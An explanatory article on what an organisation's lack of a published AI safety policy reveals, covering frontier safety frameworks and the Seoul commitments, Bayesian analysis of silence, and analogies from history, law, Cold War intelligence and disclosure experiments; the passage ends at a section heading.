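# What the absence of a published AI safety policy reveals to outside observers

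## What a published AI safety policy is and why one may be missing

A published AI safety policy is a public document in which an organisation sets out how it will assess and manage the risks of its AI systems. The best-known examples come from the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some armed forces and government agencies also publish such documents, while other developers, forces and agencies publish none. An outsider who looks for a policy and finds none has evidence that the organisation hasn't published one, but can only infer whether anyone inside it tests its systems, limits their use or has the power to stop a release.

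### Practice, internal document, public document

Safety practice is what an organisation does to find and reduce the risks of its AI systems, such as running tests, restricting access and guarding a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft. An internal document describes that practice for staff, and a published safety policy describes it for everyone else, often more briefly. Lawmakers treat having the document and publishing it as separate duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with rules abroad, lists having a safety protocol as one recurring requirement and disclosing it, often with redactions, as another.

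A company can have safety practices it hasn't written down, or a written policy it hasn't published. When Anthropic (2023) announced its first safety policy, it described one tier of the measures in it as its "current safety and security standards", so it was already working to those standards before the policy was public. An outsider cannot tell whether staff had them in writing by then.

A company can also have an internal document without a public one. For example, Anthropic revised its rules on how employees report breaches of its safety policy and released the revision to staff in February 2026 but, according to its own log of updates, did not post it publicly until 24 March.

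Public commitments, including published policies, are also an imperfect guide to what companies do. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four large developers agreed to open their systems to government testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the British testers that access, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) repeated. A summit promise is less substantial than a full policy, but expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies, saw a "persistent gap" between the policies companies publish and what they do.

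### What a frontier safety framework contains

The leading AI developers' policies have various titles, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but all are frontier safety frameworks. The core of each is a conditional promise. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the developer promises to add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model proves able to give novices meaningful help in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

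A developer making such a promise first needs a capability threshold, a description of the ability that triggers it. Anthropic's threshold for these weapons, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain the weapons and deploy them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones.

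The policy next describes the tests that show whether a model has reached the threshold. These have to draw out everything the model can do, since a half-hearted test will understate its abilities. The policy then sets out the safeguards. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

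Finally, somebody has to decide whether a threshold has been crossed and whether the safeguards are good enough. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the process and makes recommendations. Anthropic's board approved the company's first policy and reserved the right to approve changes, after consulting a separate body, the Long Term Benefit Trust.

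Not every framework has all of this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, checked the twelve frameworks public in December 2025 for nine common elements and found all nine in six of them. All twelve contained safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability. Nine contained capability thresholds, eight stated conditions for halting development, and seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing. Companies have since published fuller versions, though reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found some without numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to decide. A developer can therefore publish a framework that omits what an observer most wants to know.

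A developer releases a system card with a particular model to report the tests run on that model and the safeguards applied to it. The framework sets the standing rules, and a system card shows, at best, how the developer applied them to one model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes separate requirements in the state's Senate Bill 53 for a framework, which the company must review every year, and a report before each new model. A developer that publishes system cards but no framework has reported how it tested past models without making any commitments about the next one.

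General ethics principles are even further from being a safety policy. Samsung, for example, promises in its principles not to reinforce or spread unfair bias and to uphold human rights throughout an AI system's life. A reader can't tell from these broad commitments which test result would make Samsung hold back a product.

### Where the promise to publish came from

METR, which then worked under the name ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explained it as a move from "broad caution-oriented principles to specific commitments". A good policy, in METR's account, would answer five questions:

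- Which dangerous capabilities would make it unsafe to go on scaling up?
- Which protections does the developer need in order to contain them?
- How will it catch the early signs?
- Will it pause if the protections fall behind?
- How can outsiders check that it keeps its word?

METR also hoped that adopting such a policy would be a "strong and reliable signal" of how a developer would behave when its models became dangerous. If it is, observers can also learn something from a developer's decision not to adopt one.

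Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals (now METR) with originating the approach. METR published its own explanation a week later.

The practice became an international promise on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model at all. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai) had joined by 7 February 2025.

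The commitments reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) have two limits that matter when interpreting a company's silence. The signatories promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as their home governments. A signatory can therefore withhold material from the public and still comply, but the promise to publish a framework has no such exception. The commitments also cover only "frontier AI", which the signatories defined as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced models. A company with smaller systems can fairly reply that it had nothing to write about.

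### Why the document may be missing

If an organisation does have systems that such a policy would cover, but an observer finds no policy, there are five explanations to consider.

1. There is no practice. The organisation does not look for the risks in question and has nothing to write down.
2. The practice exists but nobody has written it down. Engineers run tests and hold back risky features out of habit or on the judgement of a few senior people.
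3. A document exists and the organisation keeps it private, or shows it only to a government. Unfinished drafts belong here too. In October 2023 OpenAI had announced a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" that it had not yet published.
4. The document is public and the observer failed to find it. It may be in another language, under an unexpected title, or in pieces. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, is a long account of how the company contains and monitors its models, and it is a web post separate from the Preparedness Framework. Someone who read only the framework would miss it.
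5. The organisation wants others to stay uncertain, because the uncertainty is useful to it. This is strategic opacity.

Strategic opacity can coexist with several of the other explanations, because it is a motive and they are states of affairs. An organisation with no safety practice may want outsiders to assume it has one, while an organisation with a thorough practice may want to hide the limits of that practice from rivals and attackers. An observer who establishes that the silence is deliberate therefore still doesn't know what safety practice, if any, the organisation has.

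The next step also depends on the explanation. A better search will find a public document that the observer overlooked, and a confidential request may produce a private one. But the observer can only distinguish unwritten practice from no practice by talking to staff, inspecting the work or testing the product.

### Who is looking, and what they have to decide

A regulator has to decide whether to investigate, whether to penalise, and whether the law should require publication. It may have powers to demand documents, and under the Seoul terms it may already hold details that the public lacks, so it can have access to a policy that nobody else can see.

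A rival state, by contrast, can demand nothing, yet it has to decide whether to match another country's military AI programme, negotiate over it or plan for accidents. If it wrongly assumes that the other side is careless, it may speed up its own work and drop precautions. Wrongly assuming that the other side is careful could leave it unprepared for a failure.

Buyers of AI systems, including government departments, have some leverage before they sign a contract and can make disclosure a condition of the sale. If a seller has not published a safety policy, buyers can ask about it before deciding whether to walk away.

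Researchers and campaigners mostly have to decide how to score what they cannot see, and an early case shows that this choice can greatly affect the results. In October 2023 the British government asked six leading companies to publish their safety policies. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues marked the answers against 42 recommended practices, giving two points for a practice clearly met, one for a possible match and none for a failure. Amazon lost points partly because it did not mention risk management in its answer. Google DeepMind lost points mostly on responsible scaling, where its policy was still in preparation. Anthropic scored highest, at 82%, though the reviewers complained that it had made the analysis harder by spreading its answers over several web pages.

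Marking companies down for silence makes sense in a ranking meant to encourage disclosure, as this one was, because a company can recover the points by writing something. The scores are much weaker as an estimate of what companies do, because a company that did the work but left it out of its answer would score the same as one that did none.

### When a document exists but may not count

IBM and Samsung, both among the original sixteen signatories in Seoul, show that whether a policy is missing depends on the definition used.

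IBM published *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) on 7 February, days before the French summit. The statement presented the company's existing governance as in line with the "core objectives" of the Seoul commitments. It described IBM's ethics principles, its internal data management and a guide to the responsible use of its Granite models, with steps from data preparation to continuous feedback. It named no dangerous capability that would trigger further safeguards and no circumstances in which IBM would halt development.

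Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is a five-page document about AI that runs on consumer devices. It contains more procedure than IBM's statement. Samsung describes evaluating each model against public benchmarks for toxicity, bias and truthfulness. It also describes a red-teaming process, in which testers attack the model to find its weak points, with four phases from planning to re-assessment. Like IBM's statement, the framework has no thresholds for severe risks. Samsung's *AI Ethics* page, last updated in June 2026, nonetheless states that the company fulfilled its commitments under the "Seoul AI Business Pledge" and cites the framework as part of the proof.

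METR left the IBM and Samsung texts out of its list of twelve in the March 2025 edition of its comparison, where a footnote called them "similar documents" published in response to the Seoul commitments. Its later index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, put them in a separate category from the six signatories that had published no framework. It listed IBM as having summarised its governance practices "without publishing a safety framework for managing severe AI risks", and Samsung as having published an on-device framework. Other writers drop this middle category. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) states that eight of the twenty signatories failed to honour the commitment. That figure matches METR's six plus IBM and Samsung, so it groups two companies that had published documents with those that had published none.

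METR's line is defensible, since the signatories had promised a framework about severe risks and these two texts are about something else, but it is less clear than it looks. METR's twelve include Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. METR found no capability thresholds in Cohere's framework and listed its main concerns as malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Those harms are serious, but they are closer to Samsung's list than to a catastrophe involving biological weapons, so a stricter reader might exclude Cohere or a more lenient one might include Samsung.

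An observer therefore needs to specify what is missing before drawing conclusions from its absence. METR found that IBM had published no framework for severe risks, which anyone can check against IBM's text, but it would be false to say that IBM has no safety policy. METR's narrower finding supports a suspicion that IBM may not have tested for those risks or may not think its models pose them, but it doesn't cover the rest of IBM's safety practice.

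## How a missing document should change an observer's belief

An observer who looks for a safety policy and finds none should become more suspicious only if that result is more likely when the organisation has no safety practice than when it has one. Statisticians call the ratio of those two likelihoods the Bayes factor. A factor of 1 leaves the observer's belief unchanged, and a factor of 10 should change it a lot.

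### The chain from practice to public document

Suppose the organisation has safety practices. Let w be the probability that somebody writes them down, d the probability that the organisation publishes the document once it exists, and f the probability that the observer finds it once it is public. The observer sees a document only if all three happen, which has probability wdf, so the probability of seeing none is 1 − wdf.

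An organisation without the practice can also publish a policy, since writing one is much cheaper than following one. Let g be the chance that it does. The observer then finds nothing with probability 1 − g. (Strictly, the observer might miss this document too, which would make the figure 1 − gf, but that barely alters the results below.) Dividing one chance of silence by the other gives

Bayes factor for "no practice" = (1 − g) / (1 − wdf)

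To use the Bayes factor, the observer first converts the starting belief, or prior, into odds. A 20% chance that the practice is absent means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The observer then multiplies these odds by the factor to get the new odds, and divides the new odds by one plus the new odds to get the updated probability, or posterior.

The factor is above 1 only when wdf is greater than g. A missing document therefore counts against an organisation only if careful organisations are more likely than careless ones to have a public document that the observer can find.

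### Two invented cases

If a commercial AI developer talks openly about its work and has safety practices, it has almost certainly written them down as a policy and would probably publish it, and anyone who looked would find it. A policy is also good for business, so such a developer might well publish one even if it had no safety practices.

The second case is a secretive military that runs on written orders but publishes few of them, and those it does publish are a little harder to find. A force with no safety practice would seldom publish a safety policy. In both cases, the observer starts out believing there is a 20% chance that the practice is absent.

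| | Open commercial developer | Secretive military |
|---|---|---|
| w (written down) | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| d (published) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| f (found) | 0.98 | 0.9 |
| g (published without the practice) | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Chance of silence if the practice is absent, 1 − g | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Chance of silence if the practice is present, 1 − wdf | 0.162 | 0.838 |
| Bayes factor | 4.3 | 1.13 |
| Belief that the practice is absent, after silence | 52% | 22% |

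Silence from the developer raises the odds from 0.25 to about 1.08, a probability of 52%, while silence from the military raises them only to 0.28. The observer should have expected to find nothing from this military about 86% of the time, so finding nothing is weak evidence.

All of these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for real organisations, and d is especially hard to measure because outsiders can count published policies but not private ones. For example, METR's list of twelve public frameworks doesn't show how many other companies had an unpublished one.

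Most of the difference between the developer's factor and the military's comes from d, the probability of publication. If the developer had the military's d of 0.2 and kept its other numbers, its factor would fall from 4.3 to 0.86. If it had the military's w and f instead, its factor would fall only to 2.6. A military with the developer's d would have a factor of 3.5, and its silence would raise the observer's belief to 47%.

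The ratio of 0.86 is below 1, so silence from that developer would be mildly reassuring, and the observer's belief that it is careless should drop from 20% to about 18%. This is because a careful developer of this sort would leave a findable document only 19% of the time, while a careless one would publish something 30% of the time.

The value of g also matters, but less. If 60% of developers without the practice published a policy anyway, the open developer's factor would be 2.5 and the posterior 38%. For the military, even a g of zero would raise the factor only to 1.19, because its habit of secrecy already explains the missing policy.

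The prior can matter as much as any link in the chain, so two observers who agree about every link can still disagree about the company. With the same factor of 4.3, an observer who began with a 5% suspicion of the open developer should end at 19%, and one who began at 50% should end at 81%.

### When historians trust silence

Historians have long debated this inference, which they call the "argument from silence". When a source doesn't mention an event, the historian concludes that it didn't happen. Many scholars distrust this reasoning. *Inference from absence* (Wallach, 2019) collects some of their judgments, including David Henige's that such arguments are "fatally weak". Henige's reason was that someone has to witness an event, record it, preserve the record, find it again and understand it, and most of the past is lost at one of these steps.

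In a 1966 article, *The Argument from Silence*, John Lange asked whether historians could turn the argument into a valid deduction. According to Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (2018), he decided that it needed a probabilistic version. Lange was not hopeful about finding the probabilities. He thought that for a one-off event it might be impossible to tell even whether they were favourable, and that historians would have to keep relying on "hunches".

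Timothy McGrew gave a probabilistic version of the argument from silence in 2014. He asked how likely it is that an author would have noticed the event, would have recorded it after noticing it, and would have left a record that survived and reached today's historians. Multiplying these probabilities gives a rough estimate of how strongly a historian should have expected to see the record, and the same calculation applies to a safety policy. If each probability is 0.9, an observer who was 50% confident that the event never happened should become 79% confident after finding no record. If each is 0.67, that confidence stays below 60%, so a missing record can be weak evidence even when each step was fairly likely.

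Milstead adds a complication for anyone who relies on someone else's search. The Victorian critic Walter Cassels argued that Papias, an early bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the church historian Eusebius never reports Papias mentioning them. That argument depends on two writers, so it has six links, and if each has a probability of 0.6, a 50% belief barely changes. Similarly, an observer who uses an index of AI policies depends on the compiler having found the document and decided that it counts. METR decided that IBM's and Samsung's documents did not count. If using an index lowered f from 0.98 to 0.9, the open developer's factor would drop from 4.3 to 3.0.

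The best-known opposing slogan is that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The philosopher Elliott Sober tested it on fossils in 2009. By Wallach's account, Sober showed that failing to find intermediate forms does support the hypothesis that two species have separate ancestries, but only very weakly. Fossils are rare, so intermediate forms would probably be missing even if the species shared an ancestor. The slogan is therefore false if taken literally, but nearly right for fossils. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, reached a similar view of the textbook fallacies, judging them to be weak arguments rather than unsound ones.

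The dispute is mostly about how often observers should expect to find evidence. Critics of the argument tend to have cases with sparse records in mind, while its defenders are thinking of cases with extensive ones. Wallach takes a test from the philosophers Douglas Walton and Sanford Goldberg, which is whether the observer can honestly say that good evidence for the claim would have turned up by now if the claim were true.

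Archaeologists can often learn from what they don't find. In the early 1930s, the archaeologist Marquet-Krause dug at Et-Tell, the mound that most scholars took to be the biblical city of Ai. She found remains from earlier and later periods but almost nothing from the Middle or Late Bronze Age. Many of her contemporaries concluded that the conquest of Ai described in the Book of Joshua had not happened, and a larger excavation thirty years later confirmed her result. The gap was evidence because people who live in a town leave a great deal of rubbish behind.

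Observers can agree that an AI company has no public safety policy and still disagree about why. A similar disagreement arose over when the Philistines settled in Canaan. Israel Finkelstein proposed a later date because the Philistines' local pottery was absent from layers containing traces of the pharaoh Ramses III. His critics accepted that the pottery was absent, but argued that this showed two peoples living apart and that the existing date could stand.

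### Silence from someone who might lie

Historians can usually ignore g, the chance that a source reports something that never happened. Milstead in effect sets it near zero by assuming that sources will almost certainly be silent about such an event. Observers can't assume this about an organisation that has a reason to look careful. Its g depends on how tempting it is to publish a false or empty policy and on what the organisation would lose if someone exposed that policy.

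Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, modelled a source who wants to make a claim but doesn't want to be caught lying. They gave 325 British participants eight short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member with no part in the policy, and was questioned either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or by a journalist in the street.

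Participants took the silence as a sign that the answer the politician would have liked to give was untrue. They inferred this more strongly when the politician was likely to know the answer and when lying was risky. The model's predictions, based on a separate group's assumptions about the politicians, accounted for 98% of the variation in average answers across the eight dialogues.

The formula leads to the same conclusion. If penalties for false statements cut the open developer's g from 0.3 to 0.05, its factor would rise from 4.3 to 5.9 and the posterior to 59%. Publishing an empty policy would no longer be safe, so a developer with nothing to report would more often publish nothing.

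Each of those politicians, however, had just heard a direct question and ignored it. A company that has never posted a safety policy may never have been asked one, and if so, its silence is weaker evidence.

### Withheld evidence in court

When a party in a court case fails to produce evidence, a judge or jury may sometimes infer that the evidence would have hurt that party's case. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. It is strongest when the party controlled the evidence, had a duty or a natural reason to produce it, and has no good excuse for holding it back.

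Under the rule in *Graves v. United States* (1893), a U.S. Supreme Court case, if a party has it "peculiarly within his power" to produce witnesses who could clarify a matter and doesn't, there is a presumption that their testimony would have been unfavourable. An AI developer has this kind of control over its own policy, since nobody else can publish it. But this control shows only that the developer could have published a policy, not whether a careful developer would have wanted to.

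Evidence already presented often gives a party a reason to speak. In *Mammoth Oil Co. v. United States* (1927), the government's unanswered evidence was enough on its own to sustain the charge that an oil company had obtained a lease through fraud. The company's principal representative did not testify, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that his silence "makes strongly against the company". An innocent man in his place would have had strong reason to explain himself.

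British judges have resisted turning this reasoning into a formula. Lord Leggatt (2021), in *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi*, called it a matter of "ordinary rationality" and listed some things a tribunal should consider: whether the missing witness was available, what the witness could reasonably have been expected to say, what other evidence bore on the point, and how much the point mattered to the case.

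The facts show how easily the inference can fail. Mr Efobi, a Nigerian-born postman with computing qualifications, applied for more than thirty management and IT jobs at Royal Mail and got none of them. When he claimed racial discrimination, Royal Mail called two managers who knew how its recruitment worked, but none of the people who had rejected him. Efobi's lawyers said the tribunal should have inferred from their absence that the successful candidates were of a different race and that the recruiters knew Efobi's race.

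Leggatt first insisted on identifying exactly which inferences Efobi's side wanted, and then found no basis for either. Nobody can reasonably expect an employer to call a witness just in case that person remembers something useful to the other side. The recruiters were sifting thousands of applications, and the tribunal had found no reason to think that they looked at where Efobi was born. Even if the tribunal had drawn both inferences, they would not have established a case of discrimination that Royal Mail had to answer.

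That first step is useful outside court too. If a company has no public framework, an observer can examine the inference that it has not tested whether its models help with biological weapons, but the inference that it is "hiding something" is too vague to test.

Legislators can also attach a fixed consequence to silence. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a person with a plausible claim for compensation for a defective product can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it lets courts protect trade secrets, which removes the most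 obvious excuse for refusing. The presumption is meant to give defendants with a good answer a reason to disclose it, and is not an estimate of how often silent defendants have defective products.

In the formula, the courts' conditions mostly affect d. A duty to produce evidence raises the chance that an innocent party would have done so, and a good excuse lowers it. Courts can also punish false testimony, which lowers g. An outsider observing an AI developer usually can't impose such a duty or punish false statements, but can still apply the conditions. A company that signed the Seoul commitments controls its policy and promised to publish one, so much of the courts' reasoning applies to it. A military with general secrecy rules has an excuse for not publishing, whatever it does in private.

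### Team B and the opposite error

Observers can also misread silence by treating missing evidence as a hint that something is hidden. In a famous Cold War example from 1976, the head of the CIA, acting for the president's intelligence advisory board, let a group of outside experts known as Team B review the evidence behind the official estimates of Soviet strategic forces. The group's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states openly that the team's members were chosen because they took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

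One chapter of Team B's report concerned American submarines carrying nuclear missiles, which were safe as long as the Soviet navy couldn't find them in the open ocean. The official estimate since 1971 had been that it wouldn't be able to do so on the scale needed. Team B pointed to heavy Soviet spending on research, especially on ways of detecting submarines other than by sound. Given that effort, it wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It added that the "implication could be" that the Soviets had already deployed some such systems and would deploy more.

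Team B hedged its claim, writing "could be" and, a page later, saying only that the chances of Soviet success were "not zero". It also had a fair point about f. If American analysts poorly understood the technologies they were looking for, as Team B argued, then their failure to see a system was weak evidence that none existed, and a confident ten-year forecast was hard to justify. A Senate committee later reviewed the exercise in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*. It agreed that some of Team B's technical criticisms were valid but found that the team reflected only one segment of opinion.

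Still, the step from "we see no system" to "they may have deployed one" leaves out the simpler possibility that the research hadn't worked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst begins with a 50% chance that the Soviets have a system American intelligence would see, a 20% chance that they have one it would not see, and a 30% chance that they have none. If the analyst looks and sees nothing, that rules out the visible system, and the other two probabilities double, to 40% for a hidden system and 60% for no system.

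The chance of a hidden system has risen, and to that extent Team B's suspicion was reasonable. But the chance that there is no system has risen by the same proportion, and the chance that the Soviets have any system has fallen from 70% to 40%. Seeing nothing cannot favour a hidden system over no system, because the analyst would see nothing in either case. Any preference between them has to come from other evidence or from the analyst's prior, and Team B's members had a strong prior.

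The same reasoning applies to silence from the open commercial developer. Before searching, the observer saw a 13% chance that the developer had safety practices but no document the observer would find, and a 20% chance that it had no safety practices. After finding nothing, the observer should raise those chances to 48% and 52%. An admirer of the company could cite the first increase as a sign of discreet competence, and a critic could cite the second as a sign of neglect. Both would be quoting the calculation correctly, and neither could refute the other using the silence alone.

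## Why silence is read as bad news, and how far people read it that way

The open developer's Bayes factor of 4.3 depended mostly on an invented number, the 90% chance that a careful developer publishes the policy it has written. Economists have an argument that this chance should be close to 100% for any organisation with something good to report. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, both made the argument for sellers who know how good their product is and buyers who don't. In Milgrom's model, buyers expect any information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product. Economists call the process that leads buyers to this view unraveling.

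### Unraveling with numbers from 1 to 5

Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5, with a fifth of sellers at each level. A seller can prove its quality or stay silent, but it cannot lie, and it earns more when buyers think its quality is higher.

1. Buyers start by valuing a silent seller at the average of all sellers, which is 3. The 5s and 4s can do better than that by proving their numbers, so they disclose.
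2. The silent sellers are now the 1s, 2s and 3s, whose average is 2. Silence cost the 3s nothing before, but now it does, so they disclose too.
3. That leaves the 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so the 2s disclose.
4. Only the 1s remain. Buyers value silence at 1, and a 1 has nothing to gain or lose by disclosing.

Buyers and sellers can work out in advance where these steps end, so nobody has to go through them in real time. If sellers of several qualities stay silent, buyers will value them all at the group's average. The best seller in the group is above that average and would gain by disclosing, so the group cannot stay mixed.

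An observer who fully accepted this argument would treat silence as proof of carelessness. Every organisation except the worst would publish a policy, so the probability of silence from a careful one would be zero and the Bayes factor would be infinite.

### What the argument assumes

Unraveling requires that buyers can check sellers' claims, so that a seller can stay silent but cannot lie. Economists call this verifiable disclosure. According to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, the result holds as long as antifraud laws are strong enough to keep sellers truthful. If sellers could lie safely, they would all claim to be a 5, and buyers would learn nothing from the claim.

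Disclosure also has to be free. Otherwise, a seller only slightly better than the average silent seller may lose more by disclosing than it gains.

Unraveling requires everyone to know that the seller has the information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that it can fail when buyers are unsure what the seller knows. Jiang's lecture slides on company disclosure, *Module 4*, explain that investors who are unsure what a manager knows give a silent manager some "benefit of doubt", since the manager may have no news. Managers with bad news can take advantage of this by keeping quiet.

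Buyers can read silence as bad news only if they all rank products in the same order. If half of them preferred a product that scores 2 to one that scores 4, a seller with a 4 could lose customers by proving it, so silence would no longer imply a low score.

Finally, the theory requires buyers to treat everything undisclosed with "extreme scepticism", as *Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019) puts it. If buyers are only moderately sceptical and value silence at 2, sellers worth 2 have no reason to disclose, and unraveling stops there.

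### An experiment on scepticism

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested the last assumption in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* with a game in which the others held. They recruited 212 students at New York University. In each round, a computer paired the players at random, one as sender and one as receiver, and showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 5. Both players knew that each number was equally likely.

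The sender could report the number or skip. The software delivered the reports, so senders could not lie. If the sender skipped, the receiver saw a blank space. The receiver then guessed the number, to the nearest half. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was higher. A sender gained only about 23 cents if the receiver guessed 2 instead of 1.

Each student played 45 rounds, for a total of 9,540 when each player's rounds are counted separately. Partners were anonymous and roles changed at random, so nearly everyone soon played both roles. But after a round, nobody learned the secret number, the receiver's guess or either player's earnings. Jin and colleagues withheld this feedback deliberately because buyers often lack it too. For example, someone who eats an unlabelled salad dressing is unlikely to find out how it compared with the others.

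The main results leave out each player's first five rounds, when people were still learning the game. Senders reported a 1 in 5.7% of cases, a 2 in 40.8%, a 3 in 88.6%, and a 4 or 5 in over 97.7%. Unraveling was therefore mostly complete, except that senders withheld 2s more often than they reported them. The withheld numbers averaged 1.58, but receivers guessed 2.02 on average.

Receivers guessed high when senders didn't report, which explains why disclosure stalled. A sender with a 2 could expect a guess of about 2 with or without a report, so had almost nothing to gain by reporting. About 43% of players never reported a 2, and 25% always did. Senders rarely chose badly with the other numbers. Given how receivers actually guessed, only about 5% of the average player's choices were mistakes.

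These reporting rates give a real Bayes factor to compare with the invented ones. Senders stayed silent about 94% of the time when they had a 1 and about 19% of the time when they had anything higher, a ratio of about 5. A receiver who saw a blank should have raised the chance of a 1 from 20% to about 56%, close to the 52% for the open developer, where the starting belief was also 20%.

Receivers took silence as bad news. If silence had meant nothing, the best guess would have been 3. The true average was 1.42 lower and the average guess was 0.98 lower, so receivers made about 70% of the adjustment they should have made.

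Players differed widely in how they read silence. About 18% of guesses after a blank were exactly 3, as if silence carried no information. Another 20% were 1, the answer the theory gives, which was slightly too low in this game because some senders with 2s and 3s also kept quiet. The best guess was 1.5, and players chose it 25% of the time. Guessing 2 cost a receiver little more than a cent, so that mistake may only show that people didn't bother to be precise. Guessing 3 cost about 13 cents, and players had 45 rounds to correct that mistake.

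### Why receivers guessed too high

Jin and colleagues checked several other explanations. Players who avoided risk in a separate lottery task did not guess noticeably higher than others. Random errors don't explain the guesses either, because the guesses varied mostly between players, and individuals tended to repeat theirs.

Receivers might also have guessed high out of kindness, since a low guess cost the sender money. To test this, Jin and colleagues had 26 players guess again in a version where their guesses didn't affect any sender's pay. The guesses went up, if anything, and four players switched from 1 to 3. Some players in the main game may therefore have guessed lower than they really believed, to punish senders for staying silent.

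In the check most relevant to companies, 34 players faced a computer that disclosed only when disclosing would earn it more. Knowing this did not make the players much more suspicious, as their usual guess after silence fell by only 0.1, too little to distinguish from chance.

Players seem to have had trouble using what they knew. In a second study, Jin and colleagues asked 120 players to estimate how often senders reported each number. Most recognized that senders mostly hid low numbers and mostly reported high ones. Yet their usual guesses after silence were on average 0.35 higher than their estimates implied. In another task, 38 of the New York players had to guess a number they had themselves hidden in an earlier round, and they overestimated it by 0.34.

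The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin model this kind of error as "cursed equilibrium". People in the model know how others behave but only partly connect that behaviour with what the others know. Their belief about a hidden number is a mixture of the correct average and the average they would expect if silence meant nothing. The New York players' average guess corresponds to a mixture with about 30% of its weight on the second.

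### The repeat at Harvard and the journal version

The second study repeated the game at Harvard Business School with 120 players, just over half of them undergraduates. For the journal version, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) made the Harvard sessions, with 324 players, the main ones. They moved the New York sessions, with 212 players, to an appendix because they had not asked those players about their beliefs.

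The table compares the two groups over all 45 rounds, so the New York figures differ slightly from those above. The last column covers the last ten rounds of a separate run in New York with 34 players, who did receive full feedback after every round.

| | New York, no feedback | Harvard, no feedback | New York, full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders reported a 1 | 6.1% | 10.7% | 28% |
| Senders reported a 2 | 39.8% | 42.6% | 85.2% |
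| Senders reported a 3 | 86.0% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Senders reported a 4 | 97.7% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Senders reported a 5 | 97.2% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Average hidden number | 1.63 | 1.80 | about 1.2 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.08 | 2.28 | 1.23 |

The 2015 paper found no significant difference in reporting between New York and Harvard. But when Jin and colleagues tested each number separately in the journal appendix, they found differences for every number except 2. Harvard senders hid high numbers more often, so silence was weaker evidence of a low number there. Harvard receivers also guessed higher, and both groups overestimated hidden numbers by almost the same amount, 0.48 at Harvard and 0.45 in New York. A longer scale didn't remove the error. When 84 players used numbers from 1 to 10, the hidden ones averaged 2.5 and receivers guessed 3.2.

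### What made people more suspicious

With full feedback, play came close to what the theory predicts. By the last ten rounds, 82% of guesses after silence were 1, and senders with a 2 usually reported it. Judging from the reporting rates, hidden numbers then averaged about 1.2, so receivers' guesses were almost exactly right. In the journal version's main sessions, guesses after silence fell by about 0.02 a round among players who got feedback, more than twice as fast as among those who didn't. Earlier experiments had also found nearly complete unraveling, and in much of that work players learned the truth after each round.

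Jin and colleagues doubted that feedback like this was a realistic policy, because it would be strange to tell diners a restaurant's hygiene grade after they had eaten there. They therefore tried giving players two kinds of summary after the 45 rounds.

One summary showed how many times senders had reported and withheld each number. Guesses improved, and over the next five rounds the share of 2s that senders reported rose from 45.5% to 73.9%. The other summary gave only the average of the reported numbers, and guesses moved slightly further from the best answer.

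The fuller summary's success is a tentative result. It came from 34 players, and according to the journal appendix, the extra tasks in New York may have had too few participants. The 2021 version's abstract no longer mentions this result and refers only to repeated feedback.

### Salad dressing before compulsory labels

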